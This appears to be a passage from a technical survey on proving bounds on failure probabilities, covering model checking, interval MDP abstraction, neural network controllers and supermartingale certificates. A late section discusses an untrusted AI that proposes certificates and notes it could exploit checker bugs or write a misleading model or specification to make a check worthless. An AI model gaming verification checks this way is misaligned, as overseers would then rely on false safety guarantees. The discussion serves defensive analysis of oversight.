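To make sure the checker itself is correct, they proved their theorems in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant that verifies every step of a mathematical argument, and generated the checker from the verified definitions. It calculates with exact fractions. They did not verify the code that turns a PRISM description into an MDP, so a bug there could still produce a valid certificate for the wrong model.

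With a limit of 15 minutes and 16 GB of memory per run, Storm found valid certificates for 396 of 447 benchmark problems using either exact policy iteration or an improved form of interval iteration. Producing a certificate usually took at most twice as long as exact policy iteration alone, and 1.5 to 4 times as long as interval iteration alone. The verified checker needed a few seconds for models with up to about 100,000 states and usually less than 30 seconds for models with up to a million. Failed checks also helped the researchers find bugs in their own additions to Storm during development.

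Baier and colleagues extended certificates to combinations of requirements, for example that a server answers every request with probability above 0.9 and fails with probability below 0.01.

### Rounding errors

Rounding can invalidate these bounds, as it can proofs about neural networks, because model checkers normally calculate with 64-bit numbers. Hartmanns tested this on a small Markov chain in which the probability of reaching a certain state is 1/2 + 10⁻¹⁸. The requirement was a probability of at most 1/2, which the chain violates, but a 64-bit number can't represent such a small difference from 1/2. PRISM's default method wrongly reported that the requirement held, as did Storm, even with its option for sound algorithms, and a third checker, mcsta, with interval iteration. PRISM and Storm gave the right answer when they used exact fractions, which are practical only for relatively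 small models.

An error of 10⁻¹⁸ in the probability of a catastrophe is negligible, but errors can build up over many rounds, and in some models a tiny change in one probability has a large effect on the result. In a 2020 competition, mcsta ran value iteration until the rounded values stopped changing. Its answer was still off by more than the permitted error in 9 of the 44 problems it attempted this way.

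Hartmanns rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so the true probability stays between them, although rounding may prevent the gap from closing. With this change, mcsta returned "unknown" for the test question instead of a wrong answer. On most processors, this safe rounding made the main algorithm noticeably slower, often by a factor of about two, but a reordered version of the calculation took almost no extra time. Newer processors that can set the rounding direction in each instruction also avoided nearly all of the slowdown.

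Chatterjee and colleagues found that ordinary interval iteration often produced invalid certificates because of rounding. Safe rounding helped, and so did moving each value only part of the way to its new level. An invalid certificate wastes computing time but does no other harm, because the checker rejects it.

If interval iteration has shown only that the probability of failure lies between 0.0001 and 0.0003, the machine may or may not meet a limit of 0.0002. The program should either keep narrowing the interval or answer "unknown". Hartmanns reported in 2021 that none of the three checkers seemed to test for this case.

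### State explosion

Model checking takes time polynomial in the size of the MDP, but the MDP can be enormous. Two of the machines together have 4 × 4 = 16 states, because each state of one can occur with each state of the other. Ten machines have about a million states, and 20 have about 1.1 trillion. Storing one 8-byte value per state for 20 machines would take about 9 terabytes. Computer scientists call this growth *state explosion*.

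Adding detail to a model increases the number of states, just as adding machines does. A model of the infusion pump that counts the minutes of a three-day treatment has up to 4,320 times as many states as one without a clock. A version of the orchard game with two kinds of fruit, two pieces of each and a raven two steps away has 90 states. The full game, with four kinds of fruit, four pieces of each and a raven five steps away, has 22,469.

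Andriushchenko, Hartmanns and colleagues (2026) report in *UMB* that model checkers now very often list every state and transition in memory. If a transition takes 16 bytes, eight for its probability and eight for its destination, a computer with 16 GB of memory has room for about a billion transitions and nothing else. A model checker can run out of time on much smaller models. In Chatterjee and colleagues' experiments, Storm usually produced a certificate within a minute for models with up to 100,000 states, and usually ran out of time above 10 million. A model of 11 of the machines has 4.2 million states, and a model of 12 has more than 10 million. Producing certificates takes only part of the running time, so without them Storm could probably handle one or two more machines.

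Several techniques help with larger models:

- **Merging equivalent states.** If 20 machines are identical and any catastrophe counts as a failure, it doesn't matter which machine is in which state, only how many are in each. This reduces 1.1 trillion states to 1,771 without changing the answer. The general method, *bisimulation minimisation*, finds such equivalences automatically, and in the orchard game it removed 95% of the states.
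- **Compressed storage.** A *decision diagram* stores repeated patterns in the transitions only once. For the orchard game, Volk and colleagues needed a diagram with 946 nodes instead of a list of 44,954 transitions. The saving depends on how regular the model is.
- **Exploring only part of the model.** A checker can build states as it needs them and concentrate on those most relevant to the question, as *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) describes. An upper bound stays valid if the checker counts every unexplored state as a catastrophe. With ten machines, the chance that three are ever degraded in the same hour is well below one in a million, so leaving out all those states would barely raise the bound.
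- **Combining tools.** Andriushchenko and colleagues introduced a common file format that lets one checker build a model and another solve it. PRISM 4.10 and Storm 1.12 both support it. In one test, Storm built a model of an attack on Bitcoin and reduced it from 11,475 states to 7,551 in under three seconds, and mcsta then solved it in 13 seconds. Storm had no answer after two minutes when it tried to solve the model with its own algorithm.

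These techniques work best when the parts of a system are alike or when dangerous combinations are rare. If twenty different machines influence each other, there may be little to merge or compress, and engineers then need a simpler model that errs toward overstating the chance of failure. Simulation avoids listing the states but gives only an estimate. A model with a continuously varying quantity, such as the concentration of a drug in a patient's blood, has infinitely many states, so a checker can't list them all.

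## Bounding the failure probability of a neural network controller

The altitudes and speeds that a collision avoidance network takes as inputs also vary continuously. The proofs about ACAS Xu cover whole regions of such inputs, but only one piece of advice at a time, whereas a collision depends on a series of advisories and on how the pilots respond. Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, therefore combined two kinds of tool. A network verifier handles the infinitely many inputs, and a probabilistic model checker follows the encounter second by second. (The first author, Sydney Katz, is not the Katz who led the work on Reluplex.)

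### From continuous states to cells

The method has four steps:

1. Divide the range of inputs into finitely many boxes, called *cells*.
2. Run a network verifier on each cell to list every action the network could choose somewhere in it.
3. Build an MDP whose states are the cells. In each cell, assume the worst action on the list. For each chance outcome of that action, assume that the system moves to the worst cell it could reach.
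4. Calculate the probability of reaching a failure, and count every cell that overlaps the failure region as a failure.

Katz and colleagues explain this with an agent that crosses a slippery square with a pit in the middle. The agent moves in the direction it chooses with probability 0.7, and in each of the other three directions with probability 0.1. Suppose that the network chooses "up" in one part of a cell and "right" in another. Points in the same cell land in different places, so each move can end in several cells, and the calculation uses the one with the highest probability of falling into the pit:

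| Move | Worst cell it can reach | Chance of this move if the network chooses "up" | Chance of this move if the network chooses "right" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0.05 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Right | 0.30 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Left | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Down | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| **Probability of falling** | | **0.068** | **0.218** |

The bound for the whole cell is 0.218, even if the network chooses "right" only in one small corner.

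None of these steps can make the bound too low. At any point in the cell, the network's real action is on the verifier's list, so the worst action on the list is at least as dangerous. The agent's real destination is in one of the cells the move can reach, so the worst of those cells is at least as dangerous too. If the verifier fails to rule out an action the network never takes, the extra action can only raise the maximum. Counting a cell that merely touches the pit as a failure can also only raise the bound. Raising the inputs to an update never lowers its outputs, so an overestimate in one cell's bound can raise the bounds of other cells but never lower them.

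Smaller cells reduce the excess. Suppose splitting the cell produces a part where the network always chooses "up", and from there the worst cells above and to the right have probabilities of 0.02 and 0.10. The bound for that part is then 0.027.

### The aircraft experiment

Katz and colleagues applied the method to an open-source system loosely modelled on ACAS X, the family that includes ACAS Xu. A failure is a *near mid-air collision*, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. The system has one network for each of nine possible previous advisories. Each network has five hidden layers of 25 units and takes four continuous inputs: the other aircraft's relative altitude, the vertical speeds of both aircraft, and the time until they are within 500 feet horizontally. Each network scores nine advisories, from "clear of conflict"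 to an instruction to strengthen a climb to at least 2,500 feet a minute.

The model advances one second at a time. The other aircraft doesn't try to avoid a collision, and is equally likely to accelerate upwards, accelerate downwards or do neither. The pilot responds to each advisory a second late and, after an alert, accelerates in the wrong direction 20% of the time. Under these assumptions, any system would probably fail an analysis that required collisions to be impossible, because an unlucky series of wrong responses could cause one. Calculating the probability of a collision takes into account how unlikely such a series is.

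The program chooses the cells by starting with one that covers every input and splitting any cell in which the network might give more than one advisory, down to a minimum size. The fastest version first runs the network at the corners of a cell. If the advisories there differ, it splits the cell without calling the verifier, and only along the dimensions in which they differ. This took 656 seconds, compared with 2,500 seconds for splitting along every dimension and an estimated 16,000 seconds for uniform cells of the minimum size.

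These cells are small where the advice changes, but they can still be too large where the danger changes quickly. The model checker therefore splits more cells as it works. If a single outcome could lead to cells whose bounds differ by more than a set threshold, it splits the cell the aircraft came from. Katz and colleagues tested this first with the other aircraft's initial vertical speed fixed at a descent of 90 feet a second. The bounds below are the highest for any encounter in one part of the model, 40 seconds before the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally:

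| Threshold for further splitting | Cells | Time (seconds) | Bound on the probability of a near collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further splitting | 340,000 | 157 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 690,000 | 218 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 2.3 million | 565 | 37.2% |
| 0.005 | 8.9 million | 1,546 | 3.05% |
| 0.005, and the same threshold for differences between actions | 12 million | 6,336 | 2.68% |

All five bounds are valid and concern the same networks and model, but the first two are useless. A uniform grid at the smallest cell size would have needed 236 million cells.

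Value iteration from zero normally gives only a lower bound, but it is safe here if it runs for at least 40 rounds, because an encounter that starts 40 seconds before the aircraft meet ends after 40 steps.

The full model, with all four inputs free to vary, took about ten days on nine processor cores. Forty seconds before the aircraft meet, the bounds are:

| Situation | Near collision with probability at most |
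|---|---|
| Both aircraft in level flight | 4.73% |
| Own aircraft climbing at 60 feet a second, the other level | 4.62% |
| Both climbing at 60 feet a second | 4.37% |
| Worst case anywhere in the model | 6.05% |

In the worst case, both aircraft are descending fast, and the other is about 660 feet below and descending more slowly.

Katz and colleagues also ran 1,000 Monte Carlo simulations from various starting points. In level flight, the bound was never below the simulated probability and stayed close to it as the time to the encounter increased. The simulations and the bounds showed the same dangerous situations, but the bounds made the dangerous region slightly larger. This comparison doesn't show how much of the 4.73% comes from the size of the cells and how much from the error-prone pilot. Katz and colleagues expect that more computing would lower the bounds further.

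A simulation covers only the points where it starts. If 1,000 runs from one point all finished without a failure, they would show with 95% confidence that the failure probability there is below about 0.3%. The 6.05% bound applies to every starting point in the model and has no sampling error. It is a probability per encounter, not per flight, so it can't be compared directly with the requirements for life-critical software. But a certifier who wanted a limit of one in a million per encounter would need a bound about 60,000 times lower.

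The method also exposed an error, early in the project, in the bounds used to generate the networks' policy. Katz and colleagues thought this error would otherwise have been easy to overlook.

### When each transition has a range of probabilities

Katz and colleagues assumed a short list of possible accelerations with known probabilities. Many disturbances, such as wind, vary continuously, and the probability of moving to another cell then depends on where in the present cell the system is. An *interval MDP* deals with this by giving each transition a range of probabilities. For a cell s, an action a and a next cell t, the range runs from

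min over x in s of T(t | x, a)  to  max over x in s of T(t | x, a)

where T(t | x, a) is the probability of moving from the point x to somewhere in t. Building such a model from a continuous system is called *interval MDP abstraction*. The survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) presents it as an alternative to giving each transition a single probability.

Suppose that the infusion pump's model divides the drug concentration in the patient's blood into three cells, and that the concentration is now in the "high" cell:

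| Next cell | Range of probabilities | Bound on a later overdose | Worst allowed probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overdose | 0 to 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |
| High | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.69 |
| Normal | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.3 |

To find the worst case, the checker assigns every cell its lowest probability, for a total of 0.8. It then assigns as much of the remaining 0.2 as the ranges allow to the most dangerous cell, then to the next most dangerous, until the probabilities add up to 1. The updated bound is 0.01 × 1 + 0.69 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.085. The checker can use different probabilities within the ranges at every step, so the bound covers every point in the cell.

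Probability ranges lose some information. Gracia and Lahijanian (2025), in *Beyond Interval MDPs*, give an example in which the system always has at least a one-in-five chance of entering one of two cells. Because it could enter either, the lowest probability for each cell is zero, so the interval MDP allows the system to avoid both. The bound remains valid but may be looser than necessary. Their alternative gives each group of cells a fixed probability and assumes the system enters the worst cell in the group. They proved that the resulting bound is at least as tight for the same division into cells. Katz and colleagues treat accelerations in the same way, giving each a fixed probability and assuming it leads to the worst cell within reach.

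### Learning the ranges from data

Engineers often have to estimate the probabilities from measurements. Badings, Romao and colleagues (2023) did this in *Robust Control for Dynamical Systems With Non-Gaussian Noise via Formal Abstractions* for systems with known, linear equations of motion but unknown disturbances. They took samples of the disturbance, counted how many would carry the system into each region, and turned each count into a range that contains the true probability with a chosen level of confidence.

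The final guarantee requires all the ranges to be right. In Badings and colleagues' largest example, a satellite approaching another while avoiding a third, the model had about 6.4 million distinct ranges. The probability that at least one range is wrong is at most the sum of their individual probabilities of being wrong, so to be 95% confident in all of them, the researchers allowed each range only an 8-in-a-billion chance of being wrong.

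The guarantee then contains two probabilities. For the satellite, it gave 95% confidence that the probability of completing the approach safely was at least 56%, and so that the probability of failure was at most 44%. In simulations, the satellite failed 26% of the time. The disturbances were deliberately strong. The 95% confidence accounts for the chance of an unrepresentative sample, but not for a change in the disturbances after the samples were taken.

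Badings and colleagues tested the ranges on a simulated drone flying in turbulence. They built one model with ranges and another that treated the observed frequencies as exact, then flew the drone 10,000 times with each of the resulting controllers. The controller built with ranges succeeded at least as often as the model checker had calculated, while the one built with exact frequencies succeeded much less often than calculated.

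Badings and colleagues assumed that the probability of entering a region is zero if no sample landed there, which could leave out a dangerous jump too rare to appear in the data. *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (Nazeri, Soudjani and colleagues, 2026) doesn't make this assumption. Its upper bounds on these probabilities always stay above zero, because a move that never appears in a finite sample may still be possible.

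The method needs a great deal of data. The test used a simulated robot moving on a plane, with 810,000 regions, nine actions and up to 25,000 samples for each combination of region and action, or about 180 billion samples in total. If a change in one coordinate never appears in 25,000 samples, the formula still gives an upper limit of about 0.1% per step on its probability. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take about 24 million samples for each combination. Few real machines could supply that many, and using a simulator again raises the question of whether the simulator is accurate.

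Nazeri and colleagues can work without knowing the equations of motion, but they need a Lipschitz constant for each coordinate to generalize from the samples to the rest of a region. They also assume that the disturbances to different coordinates are independent. If either assumption is wrong, the 95% confidence no longer applies.

### The largest systems so far

The number of regions limits all these methods. *Scalable control synthesis for stochastic systems via structural IMDP abstractions* (Mathiesen, Haesaert and Laurenti, 2024) describes memory as arguably the main bottleneck, because an ordinary interval MDP may need a range for every pair of regions. Their method can store ranges for each coordinate separately if the disturbances to different coordinates are independent. In work presented in May 2025, they obtained guarantees of more than 95% success on systems with six and seven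 continuous variables, for which existing tools returned only trivial bounds.

*ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Abate, Akbarzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of tools, suggests a similar range. Two of the newly entered tools build interval MDPs, and both were applied to benchmarks for a building's climate control and a self-driving vehicle, each with seven continuous variables in its full version. Some tools could handle only reduced versions. *IMPaCT* (Wooding and Lavaei, 2024) reports a case study with 14 dimensions, using software that can run in parallel on many processors. A grid in 14 dimensions has to be very coarse, since two regions per dimension already make 16,384 regions and ten would make 100 trillion.

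In November 2026, Nazeri and colleagues called their four-dimensional robot "previously intractable" for methods of this kind that learn from data. The ordinary method ran out of memory when they tried it for comparison. Their method, which also stores each coordinate separately, needed 3.4 GB instead of 80 GB.

| Study | Continuous variables | What the researchers had to know | Failure probability at most |
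|---|---|---|---|
| Katz and colleagues, aircraft | 4 | The full model | 6.05% |
| Badings and colleagues, satellite | 6 | The equations of motion | 44%, with 95% confidence |
| Mathiesen and colleagues, largest system | 7 | The full model | Under 5% |
| Nazeri and colleagues, robot | 4 | Limits on how fast the motion changes | 13.2%, with 95% confidence |

The percentages aren't comparable, since each depends on how difficult the task was. In the last three rows, failure includes not reaching the goal. The program also solved an easier problem in those rows than in the first row, because it chose the controller itself, usually one action per region, and didn't have to work out what an existing neural network would do. Applying these methods to an existing network would also require a verifier, and the network would have to be fairly small and have few inputs, which excludes controllers that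 work from camera images.

### The dispute over scaling

A reader commenting on Dalrymple's 2023 post doubted that model checking could work for his purpose even in principle. The reader argued that a realistic world model would have far too many states and actions for tools that compute the network's action in each state. The checker would either run out of time before covering every case or have to group states together, which would make the result depend on the quality of the grouping.

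Dalrymple agreed that grouping was necessary and that tighter bounds take more computing time. He expected AI systems to learn most or all of the groupings. But he maintained that a finite computation can give a sound bound even for a model with uncountably many states, and suggested "interval MDP abstraction" as the term to look up. If the bound were too loose, nobody would release the AI system's policy from its secure environment, and the result would be a failed project rather than a runaway AI ("a flop rather than a foom"). He did not expect existing methods to scale well. He thought powerful AI would have to help find the proofs, and that the hard part was building world models from smaller parts.

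Dalrymple is right in principle. Katz and colleagues' aircraft can be in uncountably many states, and a finite calculation gives a bound that covers all of them. The first two rows of their table of thresholds are flops in his sense, because a 100% bound on the probability of failure is sound but gives nobody a reason to use the system. A flop is harmless only if people then hold the system back, which they may not want to do if it is valuable and the proof simply didn't give a good bound.

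The reader's objection is much stronger in practice. If each of n inputs is divided into k steps, a uniform grid has kⁿ cells. The worst cell in the full aircraft model was about 0.78 feet per second wide in the other aircraft's vertical speed, and covering the whole range at that width takes 256 steps. Adding that input, at 256 steps, to the uniform grid of 236 million cells would produce about 60 billion cells.

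Splitting only the important cells helps a lot, but computing time still rises steeply with the number of inputs. With one input fixed, the most precise calculation took about 9 core-hours (hours of work for one processor core). With all four inputs free, it took about 2,200, or roughly 245 times as many. The processors and some settings differed, so the ratio is only a rough guide. If each further input multiplied the work by the same factor, a fifth would take the same nine cores almost seven years and a sixth about 1,600 years. A computer 1,000 times faster could handle only one more input in the same time.

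Work on independent coordinates gives some support to Dalrymple's idea of building models from parts. With k regions in each of n dimensions, an ordinary interval MDP stores up to 2k²ⁿ numbers per action, whereas Nazeri and colleagues' version stores 2nkⁿ⁺¹. For seven dimensions with ten regions each, that is 1.4 billion numbers instead of 200 trillion. But the smaller figure also grows exponentially with the number of dimensions and passes 200 trillion at 12. Storing the coordinates separately therefore roughly doubles the number of dimensions that fit in a given memory, but only if the disturbances are independent.

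AI could also find better groupings than the simple splitting rules in these experiments produce. A checker could confirm the resulting bound even if nobody understood how the AI found the grouping. But if the proof consists of a number for every cell, the checker has to visit every cell. For systems with many interacting variables, even the best grouping may have too many cells to visit, and the proof would then need something more compact, such as a formula that bounds the failure probability at every point.

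## Proving a bound without listing the states

A formula can give a value for every point in a continuous space, so a proof based on one doesn't need a separate number for every cell. A *supermartingale certificate*, which control engineers also call a *stochastic barrier function*, is a function B of the system's state x that meets three conditions:

1. B(x) is never negative.
2. B(x) is at least 1 in every failure state.
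3. From any other state, the average value of B after one step is no higher than its present value.

If such a function exists, the probability that the system ever fails is at most B(x₀), where x₀ is the starting state. A *supermartingale* is a random quantity that never rises on average. Certificates for finite models satisfy much the same conditions, but they list a value for every state.

### Why the bound holds

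Suppose a gambler takes $10 into a casino where no game favours the player, and never borrows. The chance of ever holding $1,000 is at most 1%, whichever games the gambler plays. If the chance were higher, a gambler who stopped on reaching $1,000 would leave with more than $10 on average, which is impossible in games that don't favour the player.

The proof for B works the same way. Freeze the value of B when a run fails, so that it no longer changes. The average over all runs still never rises, so after n steps it is at most B(x₀). Failed runs have a value of at least 1 and the others at least 0, so the average is also at least the fraction of runs that have failed. Therefore

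P(failure within n steps) ≤ average of B after n steps ≤ B(x₀)

The right-hand side doesn't depend on n, so the bound holds for unlimited time. Jean Ville proved the general result in 1939. Under *Ville's inequality*, as stated in *Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems* (2024), a non-negative supermartingale X reaches a level c > 0 with probability at most E[X₀]/c, where E[X₀] is its average starting value. Here c is 1.

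For some systems no function of this kind is any use. Mathiesen, Calvert and Laurenti (2022), in *Safety Certification for Stochastic Systems via Neural Barrier Functions*, point out that if the random disturbances can be arbitrarily large, the system is certain to fail sooner or later. The remedy is to limit the time and to let B rise on average by at most c in each step. After T steps its average is at most B(x₀) + cT, so

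P(failure within T steps) ≤ B(x₀) + cT

### One system, four certificates

Let x measure how far a machine has drifted from its correct setting. In each step a controller removes a tenth of the drift and random noise adds some:

next x = 0.9x + noise

The noise is Gaussian (it follows the bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. The machine starts at 0, runs for 100 steps, and fails if |x| reaches 10.

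The function B(x) = x²/100 equals 1 when |x| is 10. The average value of x² after one step is 0.81x² + 0.01, so the average increase in B is largest at x = 0, where it is 0.01/100, or 0.0001. Since B starts at B(0) = 0, the bound over 100 steps is 0 + 0.0001 × 100, or 1%.

This bound is true and useless. The drift settles at a standard deviation of about 0.23, so a failure would be nearly 44 standard deviations from the centre. A better certificate has to be extremely small near 0 and climb steeply towards 10, like

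B(x) = exp(9.5(x² − 100))

To find its average after one step, we need a standard formula. If z is Gaussian with mean m and standard deviation s, and 2λs² is below 1, then

average of exp(λz²) = exp(λm² / (1 − 2λs²)) / √(1 − 2λs²)

Here m is 0.9x, s is 0.1 and λ is 9.5, so 1 − 2λs² is 0.81. This cancels the 0.81 in m², so the average of the next B is exactly B(x)/0.9 for every x. Over 100 steps, the average grows from its starting value of e^(−950) by a factor of about e^10.5, so the failure probability is less than e^(−939), or about one in 10⁴⁰⁸.

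Two more functions show how much depends on the choice:

| B(x) | Average rise per step | Bound for 100 steps | Bound reaches 100% after |
|---|---|---|---|
| x²/100 | at most 0.0001 | 1% | 10,000 steps |
| x⁴/10,000 | at most 0.0000002 | 0.002% | 5 million steps |
| exp(9.5(x² − 100)) | factor of 1/0.9 | less than e^(−939) | 9,000 steps |
| exp(9(x² − 100)) | less than 16 × e^(−900) | less than e^(−892) | over 10³⁸⁹ steps |

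The function with 9.5 gives the lowest bound for 100 steps, but it gives no useful bound after about 9,000 steps because its growth compounds. With 9 instead, the average rise has a fixed limit, and the bound stays tiny for any feasible running time.

Mazouz, Muvvala and colleagues (2022), in *Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Dynamic Systems via Stochastic Barrier Functions*, proved that a linear function can never give a bound below 100% for systems with Gaussian noise. A sloping line eventually goes below zero, which the first condition forbids. They instead searched among polynomials that are sums of squares, such as x²/100 and x⁴/10,000. These can't be negative, and there are efficient methods for optimising over them.

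A formula can also avoid the exponential growth in the number of cells as machines are added. Suppose a system has 1,000 of these machines and fails if any of them drifts to 10. A grid with ten cells per machine would have 10¹⁰⁰⁰ cells. The formula is just the sum of the machines' 1,000 functions exp(9.5(x² − 100)). This sum is at least 1 whenever a machine fails, and it also grows by a factor of 1/0.9 per step, even if the noise in different machines is correlated, because the average of a sum is always the sum of the averages. It starts 1,000 times higher than the function for one machine, so the bound is less than e^(−932).

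### Training a network to be the certificate

The algebra worked because the machine's motion is linear and its noise Gaussian. When a neural network controls a nonlinear system, usually no such formula exists, so researchers train a second neural network to serve as B, since a network can take many more shapes than a low-degree polynomial. *Quantitative Verification with Neural Networks* (2023) reports that neural certificates gave tighter bounds than linear ones, and that in one example adding neurons tightened them further. Mathiesen and colleagues proved that a modeled vehicle stays safe for a limited time with a probability of at least 87%. The sum-of-squares method either gave a lower bound of 0% or ran out of computing resources.

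Training gives no assurance that the network meets the three conditions everywhere. Most methods therefore alternate between a *learner* and a *verifier*. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, describe a loop of this kind:

1. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards good results, produces a controller.
2. The learner trains a candidate for B, with a penalty wherever a sampled state violates a condition. It can adjust the controller at the same time.
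3. The verifier checks the third condition at each point of a grid, with a margin from Lipschitz constants that covers the states in between.
4. If a point fails the check, the verifier passes it to the learner as a counterexample, and training resumes with a finer grid. The loop ends when every point passes or time runs out.

The learner can estimate the average of B after a step from a few random samples, because the verifier will catch any errors. The verifier can't rely on samples because they give only statistical bounds, as *Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales* notes. Instead, the verifier divides the range of the noise into small intervals, finds an upper limit on B in each, and sums these limits, weighted by the intervals' probabilities.

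Adjusting the controller during the loop can make it possible to find a certificate. Žikelić and colleagues started with three poorly trained controllers and found no certificates when they left the controllers unchanged. When the learner could change the controller too, the loop proved success probabilities of 96.7% and 80.9% on two of the tasks, but it still failed on the third, balancing a pendulum.

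Low failure probabilities are hard to prove this way because B must be very steep, which requires a very fine grid. In these papers, proving a failure probability of at most one in a million requires B to be at most 1 at the start and at least a million in the failure states. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (Badings, Koops and colleagues, 2024) instead represents the logarithm of B with a neural network, and the logarithm only has to rise from 0 to about 14. In one example, this allowed grid cells more than 60 times wider in each dimension. The paper also gives a way to compute smaller valid Lipschitz constants for the networks.

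*Training with Hard Constraints* (Kong, Escobar and colleagues, 2026) combines the loop's training and checking steps. Its program computes guaranteed limits on B and its average rate of change in every cell, then trains the network to reduce the worst violation those limits allow. It splits the cells with the worst violations and merges neighbouring cells that meet the conditions by a comfortable margin. When the total violation across all cells reaches zero, the training result itself proves that the conditions hold everywhere.

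### What learned certificates have proved

The neural supermartingales in *Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales*, from 2021, proved that two simple systems reach a safe region with probability 1 and stay there. They also limited the expected time this takes: if B falls on average by at least ε per step, it is at most B(x₀)/ε steps. They gave no bound on the probability of entering a failure state along the way. Later work added one. In the table, "failure" means entering a forbidden region or never reaching the goal:

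| Study | Continuous variables | Failure probability at most |
|---|---|---|
| Žikelić and colleagues, three tasks | 2 | 6.7%, 7.9% and 9.6% |
| Badings and colleagues, four tasks | 2 | one in a million |
| Badings and colleagues, two tasks | 3 | one in a million and one in 10,000 |
| Badings and colleagues, one task | 4 | one in 10,000, in 5 of 10 attempts |
| Kong and colleagues, tilt-rotor aircraft | 3 | 5% |
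| Kong and colleagues, random-motion benchmark | 5 | 5% |

The bounds improved between 2022 and 2024. The later study included all three tasks from the earlier one, and on collision avoidance the bound fell from 9.6% to one in a million, with an average computing time of just over two minutes. These proofs can cover unlimited time because the noise in these tasks has a limited range.

Kong and colleagues chose 95% as the target in advance, and every simulated run of the aircraft succeeded, so the 5% figures don't mean that their systems are worse. The aircraft is a model of NASA's XV-15 changing from near-hover to forward flight. Training its controller and certificate together took about 23 hours. Their systems also move in continuous time. *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (2024) introduced neural certificates for such systems, but its method ran out of memory on the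 three-variable version of the benchmark.

Progress on the number of variables has been much slower, from two in 2021 to five in 2026, still fewer than the seven that some tools based on interval MDPs can handle. The reason is that nobody can do the algebra for a neural network by hand, so the verifier goes back to dividing the space into cells. For Kong and colleagues' benchmark, the cost rose like this:

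| Variables | Cells | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 607 | 14 seconds |
| 3 | 7,319 | 11 minutes |
| 4 | 61,228 | 71 minutes |
| 5 | 342,208 | 32 hours |

If adding a sixth variable increased the time by the same factor as adding the fifth did, the time would rise to about five weeks. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025), an overview of the field, describes an "acute need for scalable solutions".

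Kong and colleagues also handled ten variables, in a minute and a half, by testing the conditions at a million random points instead of in every cell. They report a success probability of 99.9994%, but this is not a sound bound. The test shows with near-certainty only that the conditions hold outside a small part of the space, where at most 0.013% of random points would land. The 99.9994% follows only if the conditions hold there too, and a controller could steer the system into that part far more often than random sampling would.

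Reinforcement learning might supply certificates as a by-product. Many of its methods learn a *value function*, which estimates the total reward the system will collect from each state, with later rewards counting for less. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) proved that with a suitable reward, subtracting this function from a constant gives a valid certificate. Roughly, if the reward comes only at the goal, the value rises on average as the system approaches, so the difference falls. The theorem covers continuous systems, but it applies to controllers that succeed with probability 1, and the experiments used only small finite models. A learned value function is also only approximate, so it would still need checking.

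### Leaving the search to an untrusted AI

Checking a certificate is easier than finding one. To find the number 9.5 in the machine's certificate, somebody had to notice that 1 − 0.02λ should equal 0.81, but a reader can check it just by putting it into the formula. If an AI system proposed 12 instead, this check would show B growing on average by a factor of about e^79 near the failure states, and the reader would reject the certificate.

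If the check is sound, the AI that proposes a certificate therefore doesn't need to be honest or understood. The same is true of a controller that the AI supplies with the certificate, because the check covers the controller's actions in every state. Dalrymple's expectation that powerful AI will help to find the proofs relies on this separation between finding a proof and checking it.

Checking a neural certificate takes more than a line of algebra. Anyone relying on the bound has to trust the program that bounds the networks, including how it handles rounding, and the Lipschitz constant of the system's dynamics, which Žikelić and colleagues assume the user supplies. An AI that tries millions of candidates might also find one that passes only because of a bug. This is a reason to keep the checker small and verify it formally, as researchers have done with checkers for finite models.

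The theorem behind a certificate can also be wrong. For example, Clark and Fan reported in 2023 that one kind of stochastic barrier function does not provide the guarantee of safety with probability 1 that had been claimed for it (cited in *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs*, 2026). A program that correctly checked the conditions of such a theorem would still approve unsafe systems.

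Even a perfect check doesn't show that the model is right. The bound of e^(−939) depends on the noise being Gaussian far beyond anything an engineer could measure. Suppose instead that the noise is zero in almost every step, but that once in 10,000 steps on average the machine is knocked by 10, with either direction equally likely. The mean is still 0 and the standard deviation is still 0.1, but the probability that the machine fails within 100 steps is now almost exactly 1%.

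The "useless" certificate x²/100 gives the right answer here. Its proof uses only the mean and standard deviation of the noise, so its 1% bound holds for every noise distribution with those two values. The example shows that no bound covering all of them could be much lower. The further reduction to e^(−939) comes from assuming that the noise follows a bell curve. An AI told to find the lowest bound would choose the exponential function, because the check doesn't penalise reliance on a doubtful assumption.

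A wrong specification causes a similar problem. If the machine actually causes harm once |x| reaches 1, the probability of harm within 100 steps is roughly one in 1,000, even though the proof about 10 is still correct. An AI that could write the model or the specification as well as the certificate could make the check worthless, for example by describing a world in which x never changes. Checking the certificate separately protects people only if they settle the model and the specification themselves or can check them independently.

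## Why a proved bound can fail in the world

A checker receives only a certificate and a model, so it can check the certificate against the model but not whether the model matches the world. In the 1980s, computer scientists and philosophers argued about what this limit means for proofs about software. Their arguments apply equally to a proved bound on a probability.

### The Moon over Greenland

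On 5 October 1960, the American missile-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large Soviet attack. The people who met to assess the threat didn't believe it because international tensions were not especially high, the system was new, and the Soviet leader was in New York. The radar had picked up the rising Moon, which the system's designers had not thought of. The first attempt to override the system failed because an iceberg had cut an undersea telephone cable.

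Brian Cantwell Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, asked whether a proof that the station's program was correct would have prevented the false alarm. He thought not, for roughly these reasons:

1. Before writing a program, designers form a model of the part of the world that matters to it. A model for a drug-delivery system includes the patient's weight but not the patient's taste in music.
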